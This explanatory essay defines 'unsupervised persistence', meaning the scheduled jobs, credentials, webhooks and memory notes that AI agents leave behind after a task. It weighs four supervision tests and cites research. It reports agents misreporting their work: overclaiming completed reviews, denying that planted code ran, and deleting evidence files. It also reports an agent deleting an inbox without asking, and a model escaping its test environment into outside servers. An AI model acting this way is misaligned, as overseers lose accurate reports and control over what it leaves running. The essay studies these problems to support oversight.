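# Defining unsupervised persistence of AI agents after their assigned task

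## What AI agents leave behind when they finish a task

An AI agent is software in which a large language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending email or calling online services. It reads the result of each action and chooses the next step. Its principal is the person or organisation that assigned the task and on whose behalf it acts. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, instead uses the term "owner" for the human who configures the agent, controls the machine it runs on and can change or revoke its permissions. For a personal assistant, the principal and owner are usually the same person. In a company they can be different people, as when an analyst assigns the task and an administrator controls the server.

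An agent may work for ten minutes and stop, while something it set up stays active for months. The endpoint is the moment the agent stops acting on the task. An artifact is anything the agent created or changed that still exists after the endpoint, such as a file, an account or a running program. Persistence here means that the agent or something it set up can still act after the task. Anyone who wants to forbid unsupervised persistence has to define what supervising such artifacts involves, and there are at least four ways to define it.

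The problem is fairly new because agents used to mostly reset after each task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls this older arrangement episodic, meaning that the agent receives a task, calls its tools, returns an answer and discards whatever it learned. A designer can judge such an agent from a single episode by checking that the prompt was clean and that the agent had permission for each call. That check is no longer enough once records from one episode can shape or authorise what happens in the next, or when the agent's output enters other people's systems. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that tickets, calendars, spreadsheets and shared documents can outlive the run that produced them and trigger further automation, after which correcting the agent's memory no longer undoes the effect.

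### The sales report

Suppose, to take an invented case, that an analyst at a retail company tells an agent on Friday to "fix the nightly sales report by Monday". The agent works for under an hour. On Monday the report is in the analyst's inbox, correct, and the analyst turns to other things. Still in place are:

- a nightly job that rebuilds the report;
- a process that watches the sales database for late entries;
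- a service account through which the job reads the database, with a key that never expires;
- a webhook that restarts the agent when the report fails;
- a note in the agent's memory that reads "check the sales report";
- a log file recording what the agent did on Friday.

The analyst didn't ask for any of these by name. Each has a good reason to exist, and a careful human engineer might have left most of them too. But they differ greatly in what has to happen before they do anything again.

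The nightly job needs only a clock to start it. On Unix-like systems, a program called cron keeps a table in which each line pairs a time with a command, and it runs the command at every scheduled time for as long as the line stays in the table. Agent frameworks have similar schedulers. OpenClaw, the open-source framework that Shapira and colleagues used, lets an agent schedule a task such as a morning briefing at seven every day, and each run is a new turn of the agent. The model therefore decides again what to do each time, whereas an ordinary cron job repeats the same script.

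A background process needs no trigger because it is already running. It runs without a window until it exits, someone kills it, or the machine shuts down. If the agent registered it as a system service, it starts again at the next boot. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three command-line coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that the identifier for a background task refers to a wrapper around the process, so the process can keep running after the agent reports stopping it.

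A webhook is a web address that one system uses to notify another. When an event occurs, the first system sends a request to that address, which starts whatever program is listening there. In the sales case, the event is a failed report and the program is the agent. Commercial products now offer this as a setting. Anthropic, for example, lets users of Claude Code start a cloud task on a schedule, through a web request that carries a secret token, or in response to an event on the code-hosting site GitHub, such as a new release. One task can have all three triggers. Webhooks and scheduled jobs are both dormant triggers, meaning that they do nothing until a set time or an event activates them.

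A service account is a login for a program rather than a person. It does nothing by itself, but anything that logs in with it gets its permissions. The credential is usually an API key, a long secret string that a program sends with each request. An OAuth token gives an application similar access to a person's own account. After the person approves once, the application can read, say, their calendar without having the password. Such credentials can easily remain valid after they are no longer needed. Ding and colleagues give the example of a stored credential that keeps granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. In the sales case, if someone deleted the nightly job but forgot the key, anything that held the key could still read the database.

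Unlike the other things an agent leaves behind, the memory note is only text. It affects later sessions because the agent software loads it into the model's input, where, as Li and colleagues observe, the model receives it as instructions. How much an agent leaves on disk depends heavily on the framework. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study, recovered a curated memory file, daily logs, a searchable memory database and stored credentials for model providers from OpenClaw. Another framework, AutoGen, kept conversations only in volatile memory, so they disappeared when the session ended.

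Whether a note like "check the sales report" waits for a person depends on where the agent writes it. OpenClaw's heartbeat feature prompts the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to work through a checklist file and deal with anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the agent returns a fixed all-clear message, which the software suppresses, so the owner sees nothing. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) lists both the memory file and the heartbeat checklist among the files that the software loads when a session starts. Both are plain text files that the agent can edit, but a line in the memory file has no effect until a session begins and the model acts on it. The same line in the checklist is in effect a scheduled job, because the software prompts the agent to check it 48 times a day by default.

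The remaining item is the log file, which cannot act. At most, a later agent or a person may read it and believe it.

The agent in the sales case leaves more behind than some real agents would have. Shapira and colleagues expected their agents to use heartbeats and scheduled jobs to make progress on their own, and were surprised that they rarely did. The agents mostly went back to their owners for instructions, and seldom created a scheduled job unless told to. The study covered six agents in February 2026, and its scheduling software often failed during the first part, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents leave such things behind. It does show that heartbeats and scheduled jobs were already available for an agent to use.

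### Always-on agents as ordinary products

By late 2026, companies were selling scheduled and automatically starting tasks as a feature of their agents. Li and colleagues checked five widely used agents for this feature. Claude Code, OpenHands and AutoGPT fully supported it, while Codex CLI and Gemini CLI supported it partly or outside the default settings. Three years earlier, no agents had scheduled execution.

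Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of a job that runs every night at 2 a.m., takes the most important bug from a tracking system, attempts a fix and opens a draft for someone to review. The job runs on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic also offers a local version, which runs only while the app is open and the computer is awake. Closing the laptop stops the local task but not the cloud one, a difference that a user could easily overlook.

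In autumn 2026, companies released agents designed to be always on. Meta released a personal agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September. Two days later, OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) offered developers managed infrastructure that keeps agents running for days. On 29 September, OpenAI launched Dots, agents within ChatGPT that each have their own cloud computer. According to *The Agent Board* (2026), a dot can wake itself, work in the background and hand work to further background agents, so an agent may start another agent. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. The agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

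Dots also come with considerable oversight. Riley reports that users can open the agent's computer at any time to see what it is doing. When it has no assigned task, the agent looks for ways to help, but it has read-only access to the owner's apps. Actions that could affect accounts or share information must first pass an automatic review, and a separate monitoring system can pause or stop the agent.

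In August 2026, *Wired* found code for a similar feature, a "persistent mode" in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Gizmodo described it as working until a user actively puts it to sleep. *AI开始自己“找活干”？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the code instructs the agent to treat its work as unfinished after it has answered the request, and to create follow-up tasks for itself and carry them across sessions. Under the same instructions, the mode gives the agent no additional permissions, and changes outside the user's own systems need approval first. OpenAI confirmed that it was testing the feature and said it had no immediate plan to release it.

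People want agents that work unattended. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis on waking to find that an agent had done eight hours of work overnight. The same article describes Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, running to her computer because her OpenClaw agents had lost her instruction to ask first and were deleting her entire inbox. Both were running the same kind of software. Yue's agents did their assigned work badly, but neither her trouble nor Diamandis's benefit came from an agent continuing after its task had ended.

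So persistence alone can't be the problem. A rule against agents remaining able to act after a task would forbid the 2 a.m. bug fix, even though the customer sets it up deliberately and reads the results in the morning. Popularity doesn't prove that these products are safe, and some may turn out to be mistakes. But anyone who objects to the webhook in the sales case and not to the 2 a.m. job needs a reason other than "it keeps running", which applies to both. The objection has to be to the lack of supervision. Researchers have given supervision less attention. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting state and found that the literature concentrates more on how agents accumulate and retrieve that state than on how anyone governs it or gives it up.

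### Three things called persistence

The word itself causes trouble, because people who work on agents use it for at least two other things.

One sense of persistence is perseverance, the tendency to keep trying when something gets in the way. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* (2026) describes a popular technique called the Ralph loop, a short script that keeps calling an agent on the next unfinished item of a task list. In one variant, whenever the agent claims to have finished, the script sends it back to check whether it really has. This counters the agent's tendency to stop early, and it happens before the task's endpoint. Headlines mix the two senses. When the Codex code came to light in August, TIC's en la Web's *OpenAI quiere un Codex que no para nunca* (2026) connected it with a July report in which OpenAI called an internal model "highly persistent". The site was worried about an unreleased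 model that had escaped its test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the July report was about a model that would not give up, while the Codex code was about an agent that does not switch off. An agent can have either trait without the other. For example, an agent that abandons a task at the first error may already have created a scheduled job that will run for years.

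The other sense of persistence comes from computer security. MITRE's *Persistence*, an entry in a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, defines it as an adversary's effort to keep a foothold in a system through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. The techniques in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *TA0003 Persistence Mappings* include creating accounts, altering existing ones, adding scripts that run at startup, and creating or modifying system processes. An administrator who looked over the analyst's server on Monday would find a new account with a permanent key and a new process watching the sales database, which is roughly what a break-in looks like. The agent was working for its principal, while an intruder works against the system's owner, but the administrator couldn't tell which had happened from the account or the process alone.

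Osmani uses "persistent agency" to describe an agent whose identity and memory outlive any single task. The term comes closest to unsupervised persistence but is narrower, because a plain cron job can keep acting without an identity or memory.

### Four tests for supervision

Unsupervised persistence is persistence that no principal effectively oversees. The dispute is over what effective oversight requires, and each of the four answers provides a test that someone could apply to the analyst's server on Monday morning.

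- Task completion: supervision ends when the task ends, so anything the agent set up that can still act after the endpoint is unsupervised.
- The principal's awareness: an artifact is supervised as long as the principal knows that it exists and what it does.
- Revocability: an artifact is supervised as long as the principal can withdraw its power to act, by stopping it, deleting it or cancelling its credentials.
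- Automatic expiry: an artifact is supervised only if its permission to act runs out at a set time unless someone renews it, an arrangement known as a lease.

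## The view that supervision ends when the task ends

When the analyst in the sales case asked for a working report by Monday, the request gave the agent permission to do whatever the report required. Under the completion test, that permission ended once the report was right, so anything the agent set up that can still act on Tuesday has no permission to do so, however useful it may be.

A house painter who borrows a key to paint the kitchen is in a similar position. A month later, the owner may well remember that the painter has the key. The owner could also change the locks at any time, but the painter still has no permission to come in. Someone who holds this view can accept that the analyst knows about the nightly job and could delete it, and still object that nobody asked for it to keep running.

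There is a practical argument too. People stop thinking about a task when it is finished, which is exactly when the other tests start to need their attention, whether to remember an artifact, to revoke it or to renew its lease. Under the completion test the artifact goes unless someone asks for it to stay. Mistakes in that direction are also easier to notice. If the agent removes a job that the analyst wanted, no report arrives on Tuesday and the analyst asks for it again. If the agent leaves behind a key that the analyst didn't want, nothing draws attention to it until somebody misuses it. (This works less well for something like a backup job, since nobody misses a backup until they need one.)

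### Preferences D1 to D3

The most explicit statement of the view comes from privacy research. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) sets out the preferences that people should be able to express to AI agents and have enforced. Three of them, D1 to D3, concern whether an agent may stay in the user's environment after completing its task.

| Preference | What it forbids | Effect in the sales case | Audited products with a matching control |
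| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D1, post-task presence | Any presence after the task, including access, integrations, scheduled jobs and entry points | The job, the watching process, the account and the webhook all go | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| D2, initiation | Starting anything unasked, including scheduled and background actions | The account may stay, but nothing runs until the analyst asks | 14 of 25 (56%) |
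| D3, scope expansion | Entering new applications, taking on new roles or acquiring new access | The job may run every night, but the agent may not extend it to, say, the payroll database | 21 of 28 (75%) |

The preferences form a hierarchy, so a user who chooses D1 also gets D2 and D3, and a user who chooses D2 also gets D3. Only D1 is the completion test, because D2 and D3 restrict an agent that the user has allowed to stay. D2 has an exception for activity that the agent needs in order to persist, which might cover refreshing a login token.

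The product counts come from an October 2026 audit in which Kochar and colleagues read the privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation for 30 AI products from 18 companies. They counted a product if it documented at least one relevant control. The totals differ because some preferences don't apply to every product.

The figure for D1 probably overstates how often the completion test is met. The auditors counted any control that lets someone revoke an agent's access and clear its working state, but D1 as written requires the removal to happen when the task is complete, not when a user finds and presses a button. The auditors also reviewed what companies document without checking whether the controls work. Users can't always check either. As Kochar and colleagues point out, people can inspect their own machines, but they have to trust the company when an agent runs in the cloud.

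Under the paper's default, an agent would delete a user's data once the task no longer needs it, unless the user opts in to anything more. The paper does not extend this default to the agent's own presence, so D1 applies only if the user asserts it. It leaves open whether there should be an "AI minimization principle", under which agents would leave unless someone wanted them to stay, though it calls the question worthwhile. A ban on persistence after the task would require such a principle. The paper also concedes that it is difficult to draw clear boundaries around tasks. This difficulty causes most of the problems with the completion test.

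### Bounded tasks in AI safety research

Researchers concerned about controlling advanced AI had been thinking about related limits for over a decade. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. One of the paper's conditions is that the system should construct new agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.

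They show how easily a design can fail this condition. Suppose that an agent maximises a function U_N, which scores its ordinary work, unless someone presses a shutdown button. After that it maximises U_S, which scores shutting down properly. The designer doesn't want the agent to press the button itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it, and so adds a correction to U_S that depends on the agent's first action, a:

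f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

E stands for expected value. With the correction, the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. But U_S now cancels out when the agent chooses its first action, because f makes up for any loss in U_S. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery, and a version that halts the machinery on shutdown takes slightly more effort. The agent will write the version that doesn't halt it, no matter how small the saving or how low U_S is when the machinery keeps moving.

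Today's agents are language models that don't maximise a function of this kind, so the theorem is a poor guide to their behaviour. But it is still true in general that an agent's off-switch does not also stop what the agent builds. The nightly job would nevertheless satisfy the condition as long as it stopped on command, so *Corrigibility* is more a precursor of the revocability test than of the completion test.

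Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the paper's authors, came closer with an idea called taskishness. It appears in his story about a world that plans a limited AI for emergencies, as *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled* explains. The passage, which *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces, requires the task and every subtask to be bounded in space, in time, and in the knowledge and effort they take. In programming terms, the AI has no "while" loops, which repeat for as long as some condition holds, only "for" loops, which repeat a set number of times. Arbital's *Limited AGI* similarly describes taskishness as trying to do only a bounded amount at every level of internal organisation.

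Such a bound is hard to set. *Task goal* uses the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fills a cauldron until the workshop floods. Suppose the broom is ordered to fill the cauldron by 1 p.m., and the result is scored only as satisfactory or not. A broom that maximises its expected score will still keep pouring, because its cameras might be faulty and each further bucket makes it very slightly more likely that the cauldron is full. The suggested repair is to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron at least 90% full. Even this puts no limit on what happens after 1 p.m., because a deadline for the goal doesn't restrict the later effects of the work.

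In slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasted AI agents, whose default goals are resources and autonomy, with AI services, whose default goal is to complete the task (Drexler, 2019). In an earlier EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described services as done "in bounded time with bounded resources". The definition in *AI Services (CAIS)* also contrasts services with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period. Drexler's bound applies to each piece of work, so a system can meet it and still persist between tasks. For example, a translation service can finish each request in seconds and stay available for years.

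So the completion test has forerunners here, but most of them limit what a system tries to achieve and have little to do with what it leaves running. The nearest match is *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, which treats a tool's preserving or copying itself outside its task as a long-range side effect that a proper tool should not have. That would count against a webhook that restarts the agent, but it is less clear whether it would count against an ordinary script that cron runs every night.

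### When a human agent's authority ends

The law of agency governs people who act on behalf of others, called principals. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main US rules, which courts often follow although they are not a statute. An agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants the act. That authority can end by agreement, by revocation, or when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent.

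The list doesn't name completion of the task. A finished task will often be one of those circumstances, but only because of what it implies about the principal's wishes. If the principal would obviously want the agent to carry on, the rule on changed circumstances doesn't end the agent's authority.

The rules for powers of attorney, documents that authorise one person to act for another, are closer to the completion test. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Termination of Power of Attorney or Agent's Authority*, a power of attorney terminates when its purpose "is accomplished". FindLaw's *When Does Power of Attorney End* explains that a limited power of attorney expires when the specific task ends or on a stated date, without any action by the person who granted it.

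However, the power to act can outlast the permission. A person has apparent authority when the principal's conduct leads someone else to reasonably believe that the person may act for the principal. Under the American Law Institute's rules, apparent authority does not end just because actual authority does. It lasts until the other party's belief is no longer reasonable. This is why FindLaw advises people who revoke a power of attorney to tell their banks.

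The service account's key has the same problem, since it keeps working even after the permission behind it ends. Software is worse than a human agent in one respect. The law expects a person who sees that the job is done to conclude that it is time to stop, but a cron entry can't draw that conclusion, so the end of the permission alone doesn't stop it.

### When a task is complete

Someone applying the completion test has to know when the task ended. An agent's endpoint, when it stops acting, is easy to detect but can come before the task ends. In the sales case, the agent stopped on Friday, but the nightly job had to run over the weekend to rebuild the report for Monday. If the agent had removed everything at its endpoint, it would have removed the job that the report depended on.

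Computer scientists met this problem decades ago in systems where many machines share a computation. An idle machine doesn't prove that the work is over, because a message giving it more work can still be on its way. Edsger Dijkstra and C. S. Scholten published a method of termination detection in 1980. Roughly, each machine reports back to the machine that gave it work, but only once it is idle and has received reports from every machine it gave work to. The computation has ended when the machine that started it has received all its reports.

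*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests of AI agents. It distinguishes the endpoint from outcome finality, the point after which later events can't change the result. To show the difference, Casheekar and Tangirala replayed a fixed series of tool calls without a model, so the agent's actions were identical every time. The calls asked a local service to write a value, and the service acknowledged the request at once but applied it after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. They ran each of five schedules ten times at each delay, for a total of 200 runs for each of three ways of scoring.

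All three methods recorded success when there was no delay. With any delay, scoring at the endpoint recorded 0 successes out of 150, while waiting for the write to finish recorded 150. The third method, which cancelled pending writes and confirmed the cancellation, also recorded 0, but its failures were real because it had stopped writes that would have succeeded. Removing an agent's artifacts at the endpoint could also stop work that would have succeeded.

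The researchers chose the delays themselves, so the perfect split demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how often real agents stop with work pending. A second experiment tested how one run affects the next. In 150 of 200 pairs of runs that shared a service, a late write from the earlier run changed the value used to score the later one. This never happened when each run had its own storage, or when the testers waited for the write to finish and then restored and checked the original value.

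Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public documentation for ten agent tests, including WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench. Eight explicitly described how they reset or deliberately kept the environment between runs. None gave a full rule for work still in progress when the agent stopped. Two covered it partly, six did not mention it, and the question did not apply to the other two, whose tools finish each change before returning. One person coded a hand-picked sample, so the counts don't extend to agent tests in general. But the designers control nearly everything in these artificial environments, and most still did not write down what happens to unfinished work. An analyst who sends an agent a one-line request is unlikely to specify it either.

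A more defensible version of the test would let permission last until the outcome is final. But the agent's credentials would then stay valid during the wait, and something would have to watch for the outcome and clean up afterward, which is itself activity after the endpoint. In a physical example from Soares and colleagues, an AI system receives a shutdown command halfway through constructing a building, and dismantling the structure could require parts of the system to stay active for hours or days. A completion rule therefore needs to allow a limited amount of cleanup.

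It also matters who declares the task complete. Shkolnikov (2026) observes in *Artificial Id* that models still depend on outside mechanisms to determine when work is complete enough, and that people mostly write those stopping rules by hand. Some systems add a separate check so that the agent doesn't certify its own work. This seems wise because Shapira and colleagues saw agents report tasks as complete when the system's state contradicted those reports.

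### Standing assignments

A standing assignment is a task with no natural end, such as "keep the inbox under control". If permission lasts until the task is complete, an agent with a standing assignment may keep everything it sets up indefinitely. The completion test therefore gives the longest permissions to agents with the vaguest instructions, which is the opposite of what its defenders would want.

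Shapira and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem when they told an agent to "check your email and respond when appropriate". The agent kept answering messages it had already answered, because the instruction had no termination condition. The researchers first told it to devise its own way of tracking earlier replies. After several days of revisions, they restricted it to unread messages.

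With the repair, the agent no longer returns to a message it has read and answered. It presumably also skips any message the owner opens first, in which case nobody replies. The assignment as a whole still has no end, so an agent following the final version would keep checking for unread mail long after the owner had lost interest in the experiment.

A stated stopping condition for the whole assignment, such as "until 31 March", would fix that, and software can check a date without human involvement. For less mechanical conditions, the person writing the instruction has to foresee what could go wrong, which took days for a seven-word instruction. The agent also has to be able to meet the condition. "Until you are sure that nothing needs a reply" would put it in the broom's position. And a date that stops the agent won't necessarily stop a mail filter or scheduled job that the agent created.

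Review dates need less foresight, so they suit work whose end nobody can predict. The owner looks at the assignment regularly, perhaps once a month, and decides whether it should continue. But somebody has to settle what happens when the owner misses a review. If the agent carries on, the review date is only a reminder. If it stops, the permission has become a lease, and the assignment ends by automatic expiry instead of by the completion test that was supposed to end it.

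The other option is to divide the assignment into bounded tasks. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* recommends splitting work into short stages where possible and giving each stage to a separate instance of the AI that doesn't look beyond its own result. The task "Answer the email that arrived today" has an end, so the agent that does it can lose its access that night.

Two things have to persist from one day to the next, however. One is a record of what the agent has answered, so that tomorrow's instance doesn't answer it again. The unread markers in the mailbox can serve as that record. The other is whatever starts tomorrow's instance, probably a scheduled job. A job that starts a bounded task every morning forever is a "while" loop again, but the owner can turn it into a "for" loop by scheduling only thirty runs. Division looks like the best of these repairs, mainly because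 it reduces the open-ended part of the assignment to one line in a schedule, which a person can find and limit.

### The nightly job

Whether the nightly job passes the completion test depends on what the analyst meant by "fix the nightly sales report by Monday". If the analyst wanted one correct report, the outcome was final when the report arrived on Monday morning, and the job, the watching process, the account and the webhook should all have been removed then. If the analyst wanted a report that works every night, the job is part of what the analyst asked for, and removing it would break the report again on Tuesday.

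The word "nightly" favours the broader reading, and so does the legal standard, since a human agent could reasonably believe that the analyst wants Tuesday's report too. But the test itself doesn't determine which reading is correct. The agent would have had to ask on Friday, and the analyst could have answered in a few seconds.

Even on the broader reading, the completion test excludes some of what the agent left behind. The webhook is there for future failures, and repairing one of those is a new task that the analyst hasn't assigned, though a careful engineer might regret losing the webhook. The test also excludes the memory note if it leads a later session to start checking the report unasked. But it allows the service account, which serves the task for as long as anyone wants a nightly report, and nothing in the test counts against giving that account a key that never expires.

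## The view that persistence is supervised when the principal knows of it

The analyst in the sales case would probably have agreed to the nightly job, but nobody mentioned it. Under the awareness test, that is the only reason the job was unsupervised. If the agent had sent a message on Friday explaining what it had set up, the job would have been supervised and could have kept running.

This view fits what people want from agents, including morning briefings and 2 a.m. bug fixes that run after the session that created them has ended. The completion test can allow these only if the original request is read as including them, which is why the word "nightly" mattered so much. The awareness test avoids that argument, because it doesn't matter when the task ended if the analyst knows about the job. Similarly, a plumber who fits a valve behind a wall has done good work if he tells the owner, who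 might otherwise drill into it.

Most other kinds of control also depend on knowledge, since a principal can't decide to delete a webhook they don't know exists. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed three ways to provide this knowledge: identifiers that show which agent was involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs, with the last two also covering the delayed effects of an agent's actions. As *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, designers can make an agent produce detailed records automatically, whereas a human engineer has to remember to write handover notes.

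### What counts as knowing

"The principal knew" can mean at least four things:

- the principal ordered the artifact;
- the agent, or the software around it, told the principal about the artifact;
- the principal could have looked it up;
- the principal should have foreseen it.

The strictest version of the view counts persistence as supervised only if the principal ordered it. This version gives almost the same results as the completion test, because both allow only what the principal asked for, so considering the principal's awareness adds little to that test.

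The loosest version of this view counts persistence as supervised if the principal should have foreseen it. Anyone who asks for a nightly report, for example, should perhaps expect a scheduled job. This may be a reasonable way to assign liability for harm, but a principal who should have foreseen a job and didn't is not overseeing it.

A third version requires only that the principal could have looked the artifact up, which any log might satisfy. European law treats logging and oversight as separate matters. For high-risk systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logs, while Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that keeping a log does not fulfil the duty in Article 14. (Neither duty applies yet.)

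The principal also needs access to a record of what the agent does or stores. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of the agent's actions, while twelve had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Some of those products have probably improved since, but *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a privacy audit of commercial agents, still distinguishes memory that users can see from internal memory that may stay hidden from them. If the note "check the sales report" had been in hidden memory, the analyst couldn't have looked it up.

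The remaining version, in which someone or something has to tell the principal, is the one most worth defending. It needs a record as well as a message, because people forget what they read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers give end users an interface for inspecting what an agent did on their behalf. For persistence, the useful part of such an interface is an inventory of the artifacts the agent has created and their current status.

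### How an inventory works

Casheekar and Tangirala give the most detailed design, which they call an open-effects record. It is meant for people who test agents and need to know whether one run can still affect its own result or the next run. It would be easy to adapt for a deployed agent.

An entry begins when an action starts an operation, or creates a resource, that may stay active, change later or reach another run. Reading the sales database on Friday would not create an entry, but registering the webhook would. Each entry has nine fields, which might look like this for the webhook:

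| Field | Entry for the webhook |
| --- | --- |
| Run and task | Friday's session, "fix the nightly sales report by Monday" |
| Initiating event | The command that registered the webhook, with its time and arguments |
| Resource and controller | The webhook, which the reporting system controls |
| Observation handle | The webhook's ID in the reporting system |
| Effect status | Persistent |
| Possible transition | Starts a new agent session whenever the report fails, with no end date |
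| Cross-run scope | Every later session that the webhook starts |
| Verification | The reporting system listed the webhook as active at 5 p.m. on Friday |
| Analysis disposition | Unresolved |

The observation handle matters most because it lets someone check the artifact without relying on the agent's description. When the agent stops, whoever keeps the record uses the handle to query the system that controls the artifact, then enters the answer with its time and source. "Cancellation requested" and "cancelled" are separate statuses because a system can acknowledge a request long before acting on it, as the delayed writes in the same researchers' experiment showed. If someone removes an artifact, the record keeps the evidence that the removal worked. Entries with a pending or unknown status stay open.

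This design names the system that controls an artifact, but a principal would also need to know who is responsible for the artifact and what it is for. The last field would also change, because a tester uses it to record how the analysis treats an open effect, while the analyst needs to record a decision to keep or remove the webhook.

Casheekar and Tangirala warn that an empty record does not show that nothing remains. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a general result that explains why. Imagine two versions of Friday. In one, the agent creates five artifacts and lists all five. In the other, it creates six and lists the same five. The list is identical in both cases, so no one can correctly certify it as complete by reading it alone. A digital signature doesn't help, because the signature on the five entries is valid either way. Proving the list complete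 requires a record that the agent didn't write, although a single unlisted artifact is enough to prove it incomplete.

### Who fills the inventory

The easiest way to get an inventory of what persists is for the agent to list what it left behind when it finishes, but current agents' reports are a poor basis for one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final reports with action logs from 5,851 real coding sessions and found that a report mentioned about one action in eleven on average. This is less serious than it sounds, because a typical session had 59 actions and nobody wants to read about every file the agent opened. A more troubling result for an inventory is that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. If that pattern extends to cleanup, an agent that planned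 to delete a temporary job but didn't could easily report the job as deleted.

In other tests, agents' reports omitted or misstated things the principal would want to know. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes 62 trials in which an agent ran planted code. The final report mentioned the security problem in 13 of them, and some of those reports wrongly denied that the code had run. In some trials the agent had also deleted or overwritten the marker file the code left, so only independent file-system logs showed what had happened.

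Training can improve self-reports. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a second output, a confession, after its main answer. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession lowers the reward for the main answer. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Almost all the failures to confess came from confusion, such as not realising it had made a mistake.

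This is encouraging, but the confession covers whether the model followed its instructions, and leaving a webhook behind may not break any. Confusion is also a likely reason for a model to leave an artifact off its list. A developer could train a model in the same way to list its artifacts, and score each list against a scan of the machine.

A second source is the tool layer, the software that carries out the model's requests, which researchers call a harness. If the agent has a tool for scheduling jobs, the tool can write an inventory entry whenever the agent uses it, whatever the model later reports. This works well for specialised tools but badly for a general command line, because one command that runs a setup script may install several services, and the tool layer will record only the command.

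The harness's record can also be incomplete. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. In 19 of 28 runs, one of them, SWE-agent, left requests the model had made out of its record. The harness had refused those requests, so they can't have created any artifacts, but nothing in the records revealed the gap. The researchers also gave another harness a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before so that later edits show, and altered the harness to omit or invent messages in 28 runs. The chain passed its check all 28 times, because the record was already false when the harness wrote it.

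The remaining source is a scan of the system itself, which lists its scheduled jobs, running processes, accounts and keys. A scan can find artifacts that neither the agent nor the harness recorded, but it doesn't show who created them or why. Zhao and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a mail server shows four emails from an agent's account and the agent's log shows three. People also use the account, so nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a lasting identifier for each instance of an agent, linked to its principal, which would settle such cases if every artifact carried it. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents they studied published stable identifiers for their web traffic, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

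A scan also covers only the systems it can reach. A list of processes on the analyst's server won't show an access token that the agent obtained from an outside company.

These weaknesses differ enough that each source can be used to check the others. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger, outside the harness, of every message to and from the model, every process started and every file changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record to find both omissions and invented entries. Using rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In another set of runs, the harness falsely reported a failed software test as passed, both to the model and in its record. The log of messages therefore contained the same false report, but the log of processes revealed it in all 11 cases.

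Careful reading could not replace the comparison. With only the harness's record, the AI reader that was best at telling altered records from clean ones caught only about half of the alterations. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so the experiment doesn't cover a job that first runs a month later. The results still support having the tool layer write the entries, a scan check them, and the agent explain what each artifact is for.

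### Notices that nobody reads

A principal who has a perfect inventory but ignores it is not supervising anything. The best evidence concerns permission prompts, the messages in which an agent asks to run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. The company also paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

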